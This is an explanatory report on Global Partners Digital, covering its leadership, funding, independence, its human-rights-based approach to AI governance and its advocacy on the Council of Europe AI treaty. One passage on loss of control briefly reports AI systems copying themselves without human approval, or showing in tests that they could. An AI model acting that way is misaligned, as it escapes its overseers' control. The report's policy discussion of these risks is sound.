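# Global Partners Digital: its leaders and its advocacy for human-rights-based AI governance

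## What is Global Partners Digital, and who has led it?

Global Partners Digital (GPD) is a London company that works to make human rights law the basis of the rules for digital technologies, including artificial intelligence. Its staff research policy, train diplomats and campaigners, coordinate coalitions and lobby governments in international negotiations. They argue for human-rights-based AI governance, meaning rules that take existing international human rights law as their standard and set out duties for states, responsibilities for companies and remedies for people whom AI harms. GPD reviewed national AI strategies in 2020, was an observer in Strasbourg while the Council of Europe negotiated an AI treaty, and has also argued for this approach at the United Nations.

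GPD also campaigns over who takes part in policymaking. Its staff favour *multistakeholder* processes, which include civil society, companies and technical experts alongside governments. In a *multilateral* process, only governments take part. Stakeholders can range from Google to a small rights group in Nairobi, and they do not necessarily get a vote.

### Legal form, size and money

People often call GPD an NGO. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls it a "civil society organisation" in *Maria Paz Canales*, a short biography of GPD's policy head. GPD prefers "social purpose company", and argues that this model helps to sustain it and gives it flexibility in running projects. British company law has no such category. GPD is legally a private company limited by shares, so, unlike a charity, it can pay dividends to an owner.

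A group called Global Partners & Associates began working on democratic politics and human rights in 2005 and split in April 2013 into GPD and Global Partners Governance Practice, according to DevelopmentAid's *Global Partners Governance*, a directory entry for GPD's sister organisation. But the present company dates from 19 January 2017, according to Endole's *Global Partners Digital Limited*, a digest of official filings. GPD's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2019* (2020) report an average of two employees for the year to March 2018 and 11 for the year after. The increase may only reflect staff moving from the older firm, which the accounts still list as a related company.

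By the year to March 2023 the average was 18, and the next year it was 17. GPD's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2023* (2023) reports a profit of £289,043, and its *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2024* (2024) reports £203,580. GPD paid dividends of £75,000 in the first year and £125,000 in the second, about two fifths of the combined profit, and kept the rest. Endole lists a single shareholder, and GPD names Lea Kaspar, its Executive Director, as the "ultimate controlling party". People who own and run small British companies often take part of their pay as dividends, so these sums alone do not suggest unusually high pay.

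GPD left the income statement out of its filed accounts, as the law allows for small companies. The accounts therefore show what GPD owns and owes, but not its turnover or how much each funder contributes.

GPD publishes a single list of its "current and past" funders, without amounts. It includes the foreign ministries or aid agencies of Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the human rights bureau of the US State Department, Google, and Meta (as Meta Platforms, Meta Ireland and Facebook UK). An older GPD list also included the telecoms company BT and the European Commission. Individual grants are harder to trace, but Ford Foundation's *Global Partners Digital Limited* records one of $50,000 in April 2021 to analyse policies on the transparency of internet platforms. GPD passes on some of its funding as subgrants, and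 says it has supported or worked with more than 50 civil society organisations in over 30 countries of the Global South.

### The leaders

Andrew Puddephatt was Executive Director until 1 July 2016. According to *GPD announces new leadership and advisory board* (2016), he would then become Executive Chairman of a new Advisory Board, with a say in strategy but no part in daily management. Lea Kaspar, previously Head of Programmes and International Policy, and Charles Bradley, previously Head of Strategy and Operations, took over from him and shared the title of Executive Director.

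Kaspar's background was in UN diplomacy and internet governance. She worked at the UN Democracy Fund in New York in 2009 and co-founded the Croatian UN Association. From 2012, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Kaspar, Lea*, she focused on coordinating civil society groups in negotiations over the internet, including those at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. GPD would later do similar work on AI.

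The joint leadership lasted five years. The company's announcement, *GPD announces changes to its leadership structure*, gives 11 June 2021 as the date of Bradley's departure. Companies House, the British register of companies, records that Bradley's directorship ended later, on 31 March 2022. Both dates can be right, because a person can leave a job and stay on the board for a while.

In March 2019 GPD had £100 of share capital and named Bradley as its controlling party. By March 2022 it had £50 of share capital and a "capital redemption reserve" of another £50, the entry a British company makes after buying back its own shares. GPD most likely bought out Bradley's half, though the accounts do not name the seller.

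Kaspar has led GPD alone since June 2021 and is now its only director. Rebecca Zausmer became Chief Operating Officer when Bradley left. She had helped set up GPD, left, and then worked for Women in News, a programme of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA. According to GPD's *Rebecca Zausmer*, she is in charge of day-to-day business and shares responsibility for strategy with Kaspar.

Two lawyers prominent in GPD's AI work did not head the organisation. Richard Wingfield was Head of Legal and led the legal and policy team. He now leads the Responsible Technology team at BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights and sustainability. BSR does not say when he moved.

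Maria Paz Canales, a Chilean lawyer, helped found the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales in 2005 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. She stayed on as its Global Policy Advisor, according to Bot Populi's *María Paz Canales*, before joining GPD as Head of Legal, Policy and Research. Her starting date is uncertain, but she was at GPD by October 2023, when she moderated a session at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, according to Digital Watch's *Leveraging the FOC at International Organizations*. In April 2025 GPD listed her as co-Head of Policy and Advocacy with Daniela Schnidrig. She now holds that post alone, according to GPD's *Maria Paz Canales*, which also lists a supporting role on the UK delegation to a 2026 ITU conference.

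| Person | Role at GPD | Dates | Head of GPD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Puddephatt | Executive Director | Until 1 July 2016 | Yes |
| Andrew Puddephatt | Executive Chairman, Advisory Board | From 1 July 2016 | No |
| Charles Bradley | Executive Director | 1 July 2016 to 11 June 2021 (company director until 31 March 2022) | Jointly with Kaspar |
| Lea Kaspar | Executive Director | Since 1 July 2016 | Jointly with Bradley; alone since 11 June 2021 |
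| Rebecca Zausmer | Chief Operating Officer | Since 2021 | No |
| Richard Wingfield | Head of Legal | Dates uncertain; now at BSR | No |
| Maria Paz Canales | Head of Legal, Policy and Research; later co-Head, then Head, of Policy and Advocacy | At GPD by October 2023 | No |

### A secretariat for governments

Since 2014, GPD has also housed the Support Unit of the Freedom Online Coalition (FOC), a group of governments that coordinate their diplomacy on human rights online. The unit is in effect the coalition's secretariat, which is an odd role for an organization that also lobbies. The FOC began in The Hague in December 2011 and had 42 member states by August 2025.

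The arrangement grew out of an American grant. According to *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, the coalition had no support staff for its first years. In 2014 it turned to GPD, partly because GPD already worked on digital rights and partly because it already had a grant from the US State Department, which the US government then enlarged. Other governments later contributed too. Seven of them joined the United States in funding the 2022–23 budget, which came to just over $625,000 for 2022. All eight governments are also on GPD's list of funders, so some are probably listed there because they fund the secretariat, whether or not they also support GPD's advocacy.

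An advocacy group can do this work because, on paper, the governments make the decisions. Under the Freedom Online Coalition's terms of reference, the Support Unit organises calls, takes notes, helps with conferences and reports each year on progress. It proposes its own activities and budget, and a Steering Committee of member governments approves them. Coalition statements pass under a "silence procedure" unless a member state objects in writing before a deadline, normally fifteen days. GPD has no vote. In the Coalition's *Structure*, the member states call the unit a "neutral, third party secretariat".

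The Support Unit does more than take notes. When a country applies to join, the unit writes the report on its human rights record that the governments then consider. The unit also runs the application process for the Advisory Network, the coalition's main multistakeholder channel, which has up to 30 members from civil society, business, universities and technical organisations. Members can advise and suggest topics for statements, but they do not make decisions. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC AN Terms of Reference 2026* (2026) sets two-year terms for members and selection criteria that include expertise, geographic diversity and balance between groups. GPD's employees therefore administer the process by which other campaigners, some of them GPD's partners or its competitors for grants, get regular access to several dozen foreign ministries.

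GPD and the coalition's Support Unit also share people. Perarnaud's *IGF 2019* reports on a session where Puddephatt, who had given up the executive post, appeared as Head of the Support Unit. DFRLab found that GPD's Executive Director ran the unit in 2022 with three dedicated staff. The Kyoto session that Canales moderated was a coalition event, and her co-moderator came from the Support Unit. In August 2025, GPD advertised in *Programme Lead, FOC Support Unit* for a new head of the unit who would work closely with GPD's Executive Director, raise funds, and represent both GPD and the coalition to outsiders. When the Freedom Online Coalition sent the UN its input for the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in 2024, the contact was a Support Unit officer with a GPD e-mail address. That is normal for a secretariat, but GPD was also lobbying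 over the same agreement in its own name.

### How independent is it?

DFRLab reported in 2022 that some people saw a conflict of interest in an organisation that serves the coalition and also campaigns in the same field, because the double role could give it "asymmetric influence". DFRLab had interviewed civil society leaders and former officials for its study, but it did not attribute the complaint to anyone or describe a case in which GPD had misused its position. Even without such a case, the concern is plausible because a secretariat knows early what governments are planning and whom to contact, an advantage other advocacy groups would value highly.

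GPD's funding raises the opposite worry, that the governments and companies might influence GPD. Human-rights-based AI governance would bind the states that fund GPD and put responsibilities on Google and Meta. A group in that position has reason to soften its advocacy, which is very hard to detect from outside. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute told Jahangir (2025), in *100 Days of Trump*, that when other funding dries up and technology companies step in, civil society groups become less able to resist them. Diya was talking about the whole field and did not mention GPD.

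GPD's answer is a pledge to accept only funding that lets it protect its independence, transparency and integrity. In a recruitment profile, it also promises that it "will never compromise on our purpose and values". GPD describes the Support Unit's role as neutral, and the unit has its own staff. The Steering Committee controls the unit's budget and programme, which is a real check on that part of the business. The safeguards on the advocacy side look thinner. The pledge doesn't cap any one funder's share or assign an outside body to enforce it. One person is executive head, sole director and controlling owner, and an advisory board has no legal power to overrule her. Without an income statement, nobody outside GPD can check whether it could afford to lose its largest funder.

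None of this is evidence that a funder has changed a GPD position. A better test is to compare what GPD asked for with what its funders wanted, which is partly possible for the AI negotiations.

### The American cuts

The United States was the Support Unit's first funder, which left GPD exposed when the new administration froze foreign aid in January 2025. By March the administration had ended 86% of awards from USAID, the main aid agency, and 41% of those from the State Department, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). Jahangir cited a survey in which 71% of digital rights groups in Global Majority countries (those of Africa, Asia, Latin America and similar regions) had already scaled back their programmes. Freedom House, a much larger American organisation, lost a State Department grant that paid for half of its annual report on internet freedom.

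The United States then left the Freedom Online Coalition (FOC). A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed the FOC among the organisations from which the country would withdraw (Federal Register, 2026), and the coalition received formal notice on 10 February.

It is unclear whether GPD itself lost American funding. The State Department funded it at some point, but neither its undated list of funders nor its accounts to March 2024 show whether any of that funding was still running in 2025. The Support Unit, at least, was still hiring in August 2025, on an initial 12-month contract.

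GPD listed 15 staff in April 2025 and 11 in September 2026. The Support Unit had three people on both lists, so the entire reduction was in the rest of the company, where the number of people with policy, legal or advocacy titles fell from six to three. GPD gives no reason on either list. The cause could be a lost grant, the end of a project or staff leaving for other jobs.

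## What does GPD mean by human-rights-based AI governance?

GPD's position on AI has stayed much the same through changes in its leadership and funding. Its staff argue that governments already share a standard in international human rights law, so they do not need a new set of values for AI. The fullest statement of this view is the 2023 explainer *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?*, which GPD still lists on its AI hub page. It has five principles: base AI policy on human rights law, match obligations to risk, design and use AI in an open and inclusive way, be transparent, and hold designers and deployers accountable for harm.

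### From rights to remedies

GPD gives the example of a person denied safe asylum at a border because of an AI system's decision. The right to life is at stake, since the refusal may send that person back into danger. The right to non-discrimination is also at stake if the system makes more mistakes about some nationalities than others. These rights apply whether an official or a machine makes the decision. GPD therefore wants new AI rules only where existing ones cannot give enough protection.

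That still leaves plenty of room for new rules. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, says in its *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* that the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Equality Act 2010 already cover some uses of AI, but that Parliament did not design them for advanced systems.

The government and the company that built the asylum system have different duties. States have legal obligations to respect, protect and promote human rights, including by protecting people from abuses by companies. Companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, but they are not a treaty, and a company does not break international law merely by ignoring them.

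GPD wants designers, developers and deployers to assess risks to human rights throughout a system's life, and to share the results with each other, the affected communities, oversight authorities and the public. It also wants obligations to increase with the risk. The border authority would also have to tell the applicant that AI played a part, even if an official made the final decision after seeing the system's suggestion. The developer would have to disclose where the training data came from and how it trained the model and tested it before launch. GPD accepts that this costs money, and wants regulators to help small firms comply.

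If the decision was wrong, the applicant needs a way to challenge it and get redress. GPD wants the law to assign liability to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm, so that the authority and its supplier cannot just blame each other. The explainer is vaguer about who should supervise this, but in its earlier work on national strategies GPD suggested giving existing human rights institutions, data protection authorities and equality bodies the skills to handle AI, and creating new bodies only to fill gaps.

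The approach also covers how governments write the rules. GPD wants civil society, companies and governments from the Global South to take an active part, partly because they may know about harms that officials in Europe or North America would miss.

### Why not ethics?

When GPD began this work, the main alternative to a human-rights approach was ethics. Governments and companies were publishing voluntary principles that called for AI to be fair, transparent or "human-centric". GPD's *Notes towards a study of National AI Strategies* (2019) objected that "ethics" is more ambiguous than human rights. India's discussion of AI policy, for example, used the word without defining it.

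GPD does not object to ethics as a supplement to human rights, which it treats as a minimum that governments can exceed. But it worries that if ethics replaces human rights, governments will drop the obligations they find inconvenient. Human rights law also has wide international recognition and defines separate roles for states and companies. A new ethical code would have to gain that recognition and define those roles from scratch.

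The argument about remedies seems stronger to me than the one about recognition, since many governments recognise human rights and violate them anyway.

 

GPD is also a little unfair to UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. GPD's explainer cites it as an approach "grounded purely in ethics", but the first value in the Recommendation is respect for human rights.

### Red lines

GPD thinks no safeguard is enough for some AI systems. *Drawing the Line* (2026), which GPD published just before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva, calls for red lines, meaning prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights. Its examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. GPD had already included bans and moratoriums in its 2023 explainer.

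Under human rights law, governments may restrict rights such as privacy only if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. GPD argues that some uses of AI can never pass this test, because the harm is inherent in the system's purpose. By this reasoning, a ban on those uses, or "red line", would apply existing law rather than create a new obligation.

This argument is stronger for some of the examples than for others. Courts usually judge proportionality case by case, while a ban rules out every use in advance, so GPD needs to show that every version of a banned system would be disproportionate. That is plausible for a government score used to decide which citizens may travel. "Predictive policing" is much broader, and could include a forecast of burglaries by district or a score for how likely a named person is to commit a crime. GPD asks governments to help define the scope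 of the bans, and promised a policy brief on how to define and enforce them.

### The review of national AI strategies

GPD first tested governments against this standard in a study with Stanford University's Global Digital Policy Incubator. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2020) covered the strategies that governments had adopted before 1 January 2020, which numbered 25 according to GPD's *GPD and Stanford GDPi publish 2021 edition of report* (2021). The second edition, dated April 2021, extended the cut-off to 1 March 2021 and covered more than 30 states and two regional strategies. The researchers also interviewed seven human rights defenders and AI governance experts. They could not get authoritative English translations of the strategies of Poland, Cyprus, Latvia and Indonesia.

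The second edition of *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021) found that most strategies mentioned human rights, usually in passing. Only "a small number" went into some depth. The report gives no count but names Denmark and the Netherlands as examples. Governments were often precise about research spending and training, but vague about how they would protect rights.

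Their table of specific rights lists 15 countries whose strategies or accompanying ethics documents mentioned privacy, and 13 plus the EU for equality or non-discrimination. Only four (Australia, Denmark, Malta and the Netherlands) are listed for the right to an effective remedy, which is essential to GPD's approach.

Bradley and colleagues made six recommendations:

- Include human rights throughout the strategy, and not only in a chapter on ethics.
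- Commit to specific steps to protect them.
- Create incentives or requirements, such as making research funding depend on a human rights impact assessment.
- Check whether victims can complain and get a remedy.
- Promote human rights in international AI negotiations.
- Involve human rights experts and affected groups in the drafting.

Canada's foreign ministry commissioned both editions, and Canada's own strategy was among those reviewed. There is no obvious sign of favouritism. Canada does not appear in the table of specific rights, though a footnote points readers to its directive on automated decision-making.

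### Applying the test to Norway

The first annex of the second edition contains an assessment tool with 32 criteria under 13 headings, from research funding to foreign policy. The tool has no scoring system, so users have to judge whether a strategy meets each criterion. Under three of the headings, the annex quotes enough of Norway's 2020 strategy for a reader to try out five of the criteria.

| Criterion | What Norway wrote | Does it pass? |
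|---|---|---|
| 1A: explain how AI could help and harm human rights | Norway should lead in AI that respects individual rights, which could give it a competitive advantage | Partly; it names a benefit but no specific harm |
| 1B: make human rights an objective or principle | AI in Norway should respect human rights and democracy | Yes |
| 4A: include human rights in AI education | Universities ought to consider how to include privacy and ethics | Partly; privacy is only one right, and the wording is weak |
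| 9A: explain how human rights principles apply to AI | AI should follow ethical principles and respect human rights | No; it does not explain how they apply |
| 9B: set out specific steps to protect human rights | The government will create a forum for enforcement bodies and "encourage" industry standards | Partly; the forum is specific, but much of the rest is encouragement |

These results apply only to the quoted passages, and Norway may have met more of the criteria elsewhere in its strategy. Still, Bradley and colleagues chose these passages as examples of good practice, which suggests the general standard was low. They gave no examples under five headings, including AI in government and AI in the private sector, where the criteria on challenging decisions and getting a remedy appear.

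A bigger problem is that a government can meet the report's criteria on paper while violating human rights. The annex quotes Russia's strategy as good practice for criterion 1B because it lists the protection of human rights among its basic principles. Elsewhere in the report, Bradley and colleagues say that Russia protects human rights poorly, citing its Freedom House score of 20 out of 100. They warn that some governments may use the language of human rights just to make a strategy look legitimate.

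### From strategies to systems

By 2023, national strategies were only a small part of AI governance. Kaspar counted more than 50 active international initiatives in GPD's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023). Nearly a quarter came from the UN system, and only two, the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act, aimed to set binding rules across borders. GPD says it last updated the research in February 2026, but the post still describes the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit as upcoming, so the count is probably old.

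Kaspar found few real opportunities for civil society to take part. The G7, for instance, published its guiding principles for AI developers three working days after the last deadline for comments. She advised human rights groups with little time and money to keep following the initiatives that could produce binding rules with global reach, while pushing for better access to all of them. She named the Freedom Online Coalition as one of the few initiatives with an explicit human rights approach, but did not mention that GPD runs its secretariat.

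GPD's latest work is about individual systems. Payne and Canales (2026), in *Human Rights Impact Assessment for Digital Public Infrastructure*, offer a method for assessing the shared systems through which people reach public services, such as digital identity and payments. Not all of these use AI, but they often bring more automated decisions. The assessment has four stages:

1. **Planning and context:** define the system, find out who uses it and whom it might exclude, and study the local law and politics.
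2. **Data collection and risk measurement:** gather evidence on which rights are at risk, and judge how severe, likely, widespread and reversible the harm would be.
3. **Mitigation:** design and introduce safeguards or remedies.
4. **Ongoing evaluation:** monitor the results and adapt as the system changes, up to and including its closure.

Payne and Canales discuss Uganda's national identity system. Reports documented that it excluded more than 500,000 people, and biometric failures affected elderly and rural people most. In the first stage of their method, an assessor would ask whether officials planned to use the system for elections, as they did in 2021. In the second, the assessor would measure how often fingerprint checks failed and for whom. A safeguard might be another way to prove identity at the polling station, and the government would then have to check that it worked.

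This is much more practical than a list of principles. Payne and Canales even cite the Freedom Online Coalition's own 2025 principles on digital public infrastructure as an example of guidance that can be hard to apply. But they call their document "a framework, not a tool", and leave the indicators, templates and evidence-gathering procedures to later work, so two assessors could follow it and reach different conclusions about the same system.

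### Three objections

**Human rights law binds states more directly than companies.** This matters for AI because private companies build most of the leading systems. GPD has described the difference inconsistently. In its 2023 explainer, GPD wrote that states are "obliged" and companies have a "responsibility", which is the usual legal position. In its 2026 post on red lines, it described human rights law as "binding both states and companies", which overstates the law.

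The best reply, given in the strategies review, is that states must protect people from abuses by businesses, so they can pass national laws that turn a company's responsibility into a legal duty. That works if the government is willing to act and can enforce the law against the company. Bradley and colleagues admit that foreign developers may be difficult to regulate, and Payne and Canales add that even countries with strong legal systems can struggle to make foreign suppliers comply. GPD proposes international cooperation but does not explain what a small country should do if the developer's home government refuses to cooperate.

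**Human rights law is too general to settle hard trade-offs.** GPD concedes in the explainer that human rights protections are often "broadly worded" and difficult to apply to new technologies. It gives the example of facial recognition, which can help police find a missing person but can also lead them to arrest the wrong person. Human rights law does not set an acceptable error rate.

Bradley and colleagues reply that the law allows restrictions on rights under defined conditions, including when two rights conflict, and that governments should therefore start the analysis before they face hard decisions. This is a fair defence, because the police must explain why they need the system and whether something less intrusive would do in order to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. A promise of "ethical AI" doesn't require that explanation. But reasonable people can apply the same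 tests and disagree. GPD also wants developers to protect privacy and to check for discrimination, and checking may require sensitive data about ethnicity or disability. The explainer has no rule for choosing between privacy and these checks.

Human rights law was not written with loss of control over AI in mind. Kaspar noted in 2023 that some people use "safety" to refer to advanced systems escaping human control, while others use it to refer to harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and surveillance. GPD works almost entirely on the existing harms. The explainer calls artificial general intelligence "speculative", and the red lines post does not propose a ban aimed at loss of control.

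Other campaigners disagree about whether this is a gap. Access Now, a digital rights group, complains that "science fiction risks that will never materialize" distract regulators from real abuses. That claim is hard to maintain now. A World Economic Forum article (2025) lists possible red lines for AI behaviour, including a ban on systems copying themselves without human approval, and links to cases where systems have crossed some of them, or have shown in tests that they could. The Global Call for AI Red Lines takes the more convincing position of warning about both human rights violations and the loss of human control.

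GPD could do the same without giving up its approach. An AI system that escaped control could threaten the right to life, which states must protect, and GPD has always said that governments may go beyond what human rights require. But Bradley and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that human control of technology is less clearly linked to human rights than privacy or non-discrimination is. GPD's definition of a red line is another obstacle, because it covers harms inherent in a system's purpose, and loss of control would usually be an accident. In the same post, GPD asks the UN's scientific panel to prioritise evidence on "high-risk AI capabilities", which could include the ability to evade control. It does not say which capabilities it means, or what governments should do if a developer cannot show that a system will stay under control.

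## What did GPD want from the Council of Europe's AI convention, and what did it get?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, was GPD's best chance to put its approach into law. The Council is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. It prepared and negotiated the convention between 2019 and 2024, and GPD took part in both stages. GPD got a treaty based on human rights law, with a chapter on remedies, but governments can choose how to apply it to private companies and can leave out national security altogether.

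### From CAHAI to a treaty

In 2019 the Council of Europe set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a paper on "possible elements" of a legal framework. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), first met on 4 April 2022 and finished negotiating in March 2024. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

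The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations. So did 68 observers from civil society and industry, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). GPD was one of these observers.

Observers such as GPD could attend CAI's plenary sessions and had the same right to speak as anyone else. But only potential signatories could join the drafting group, where states worked out the wording, according to *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that coordinated much of the civil society campaign. In July 2023, GPD and ten other groups protested that this exclusion broke with the Council of Europe's usual practice.

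### What GPD asked for

GPD set out its own position in *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, a consultation response that Richard Wingfield, its Head of Legal, filed in April 2021. He chose the option that defined AI in terms of automated decision-making, which he wrote "strikes the best balance". He thought a definition limited to machine learning would be too narrow, and that having no definition would leave the law unclear.

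The questionnaire also asked for the three areas where AI posed the highest risk. Wingfield objected to such a "binary" choice, but named justice, law enforcement and national security. He listed four gaps in existing law: meaningful consent to the use of personal data, useful transparency, effective remedies against both public bodies and companies, and ways to restrict AI applications when safeguards cannot reduce the risks enough. He also suggested a committee to evaluate how states carried out the treaty. He was more cautious about liability, writing that the threat of it "should in no way stifle the development of AI".

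GPD's request to give states outside the Council of Europe more say probably made its other requests harder to get. Wingfield wanted this because he thought a purely European treaty would lack global legitimacy and other forums might produce competing rules. Non-European states joined, and some of them, above all the United States, then resisted applying the treaty directly to companies.

After this response, GPD made most of its public demands in coalitions:

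- **December 2021:** GPD and three other groups regretted that many member states wanted to narrow the scope of the treaty, in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*.
- **April 2022:** The groups went further in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Civil Society Statement ahead of the Inaugural Meeting of the Committee* (2022). They said civil society "would oppose a new instrument" unless it covered AI comprehensively, including for national security. They also wanted it to cover civilian uses of "dual use" systems, which can serve military purposes too. AlgorithmWatch drafted this statement, and GPD was one of five groups that supported it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement ahead of negotiations on legal framework on AI*.
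- **October 2022:** The EU had in effect suspended its members' participation while it sorted out who would negotiate for them. GPD endorsed CAIDP's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Treaty on AI* (2022), which urged the EU not to delay the talks. CAIDP is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group.
- **January 2023:** GPD and six other groups asked CAI to prohibit AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as "inherently discriminatory uses of biometrics", in Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023).
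- **July 2023:** Eleven groups made eight demands in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI, Rule of Law* (2023), including public impact assessments and independent enforcement. On bans they now asked for less. The treaty would set criteria, and each state would ban certain applications where this was "appropriate and necessary".
- **Early 2024:** About 50 organisations signed ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, published shortly before the final plenary. It had only two demands: cover the public and private sectors equally, and reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

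The coalition grew while its list of demands got shorter, which suggests that the campaign had become defensive. In July 2023, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch had already written in *Battle in Strasbourg* of fears that states would weaken the treaty.

### What the treaty says

The table below compares these requests with the final text (Council of Europe, 2024). The table also covers labour, health and the environment, which GPD raised in its assessment of the treaty.

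| Issue | What GPD wanted | Final text | Did GPD get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The same coverage as public bodies | Art. 3(1)(b): states must address the risks, but choose how | Partly |
| National security and defence | No blanket exemptions | Art. 3(2): states need not apply the treaty to national security; Art. 3(4): defence is outside its scope | No |
| Bans | Prohibitions, or at least clear criteria for them | Art. 16(4): states must assess whether bans are needed | Mostly no |
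| Risk assessment | Mandatory and public for public bodies and high-risk systems | Art. 16(1)–(3): mandatory risk management, with no duty to publish | Partly |
| Labour, health and the environment | Standalone provisions | Mentioned in the preamble; Art. 19 adds environmental implications to public consultation | No |

The treaty's provisions on risk assessment come closest to what GPD wanted. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and these measures must include documentation. But the treaty doesn't create the public registry requested in the July 2023 statement. Under Article 14, the people affected by a system receive information about it only "where appropriate and applicable".

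The article on bans is weak because it requires a state to assess the need for a ban only on uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state that finds no such uses has nothing to assess. The Council of Europe describes this as the "possibility" of introducing red lines. GPD expected bans to differ between countries, with EU countries banning social scoring under the EU's AI Act while others might allow it.

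States that use the national security exemption must still act consistently with international law, including human rights law. That condition adds little, because international law already bound them. The exemption frees them from the treaty's specific duties on documentation, complaints and risk management. In 2021, GPD had called national security one of the three most dangerous areas.

GPD had little chance of getting the treaty to cover defence, which the Council of Europe's founding statute puts outside the organisation's powers. But the treaty has no separate exemption for dual-use systems, so on a plain reading it covers their civilian uses, as the coalition's April 2022 statement had asked. There is no public evidence that the statement led to this outcome.

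None of the joint statements asked for standalone provisions on labour, health or the environment, but GPD counted these among the points it had championed with other groups. It may have argued for them in plenary. GPD also said its Global Majority partners had pointed out that the treaty neglected priorities outside the Global North.

The coalition also failed to win a more basic demand, that the treaty treat rights as rights rather than as principles and put international law above national law. Chapter III instead contains "principles", which each state implements in a manner "appropriate to its domestic legal system".

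### The compromise on companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, such as a company hired to run a border agency's asylum software. For all other private activity, such as a bank using AI to decide on loans, each state has two options.

A state can apply the duties in Chapters II to VI to companies. It would then need measures to ensure, for example, that a customer who may have been discriminated against by a bank's AI system could get enough information to contest the decision and could complain to an authority. The state can instead take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks, as long as they fit the treaty's object and purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change it at any time.

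The treaty does not define "other appropriate measures". In *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), GPD said they could be as weak as non-binding codes or self-regulation. A government could therefore leave the bank to follow a voluntary code and still claim to have complied with the treaty.

But the first option is also less strict than it sounds. The explanatory report says states may use "non-legally binding measures" to carry out the treaty in general. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it suggests that even equal coverage would not have guaranteed binding national rules for companies. The first option does at least give campaigners specific duties to hold a government to.

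### Was it a good deal?

In April 2024, GPD called itself "cautiously optimistic" about the convention. It criticised the treatment of companies, the national security exemption, and the lack of red lines, clear risk criteria, and provisions on labour, health and the environment. But it thought the outcome was "undoubtedly better" than excluding the private sector completely, and that the world needed internationally agreed standards for AI. It also welcomed the chapter on remedies and saw a future role for civil society in the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of states that will oversee the treaty. It said similar arrangements under the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty had helped to protect rights.

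GPD's qualified support for a treaty that lets states exempt national security is hard to reconcile with the April 2022 statement, in which it joined a threat to oppose any treaty that did not cover national security. GPD may have decided that an imperfect treaty was better than none, but its assessment does not mention the earlier threat.

Other human rights lawyers were harsher. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, written for the International Commission of Jurists, Babická and Giacomin (2024) said that the vague duty on companies was "jeopardizing the overall aim of the Convention". They also objected to Article 3(3), which excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, because they feared that developers could build systems that violate human rights from the start. But the treaty does apply if testing could interfere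 with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, an important exception that their account leaves out.

A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, likewise regretted the unequal coverage of public and private actors. But Babická and Giacomin called the treaty's adoption a "crucial step", and both they and the committee wanted states to apply it fully to companies. GPD wanted the same, so it disagreed with them more about how good the text was than about what to do next.

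The case for the compromise is that it kept non-European states in the treaty. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to exclude the private sector. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so a treaty without the United States would have had much less reach. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, PACE also accepted that the drafters had to accommodate different legal and political traditions.

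This argument depends on what the United States and the others do with the treaty. If they ratify it and then rely on voluntary codes, the compromise will have brought them into the treaty but done little to protect people from their companies. GPD's best outcome would be for them to join now and strengthen their declarations later, which the treaty allows.

The dispute also tests GPD's independence. Its funders included the American and British governments, as well as Google and Meta, which had an obvious interest in weaker rules for companies. GPD publicly opposed the exemption and named the United States as the exemption's main supporter. This is good evidence that its funders did not dictate its position on this issue, though it doesn't show whether they affected the tone of the final assessment.

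### Where the treaty stands now

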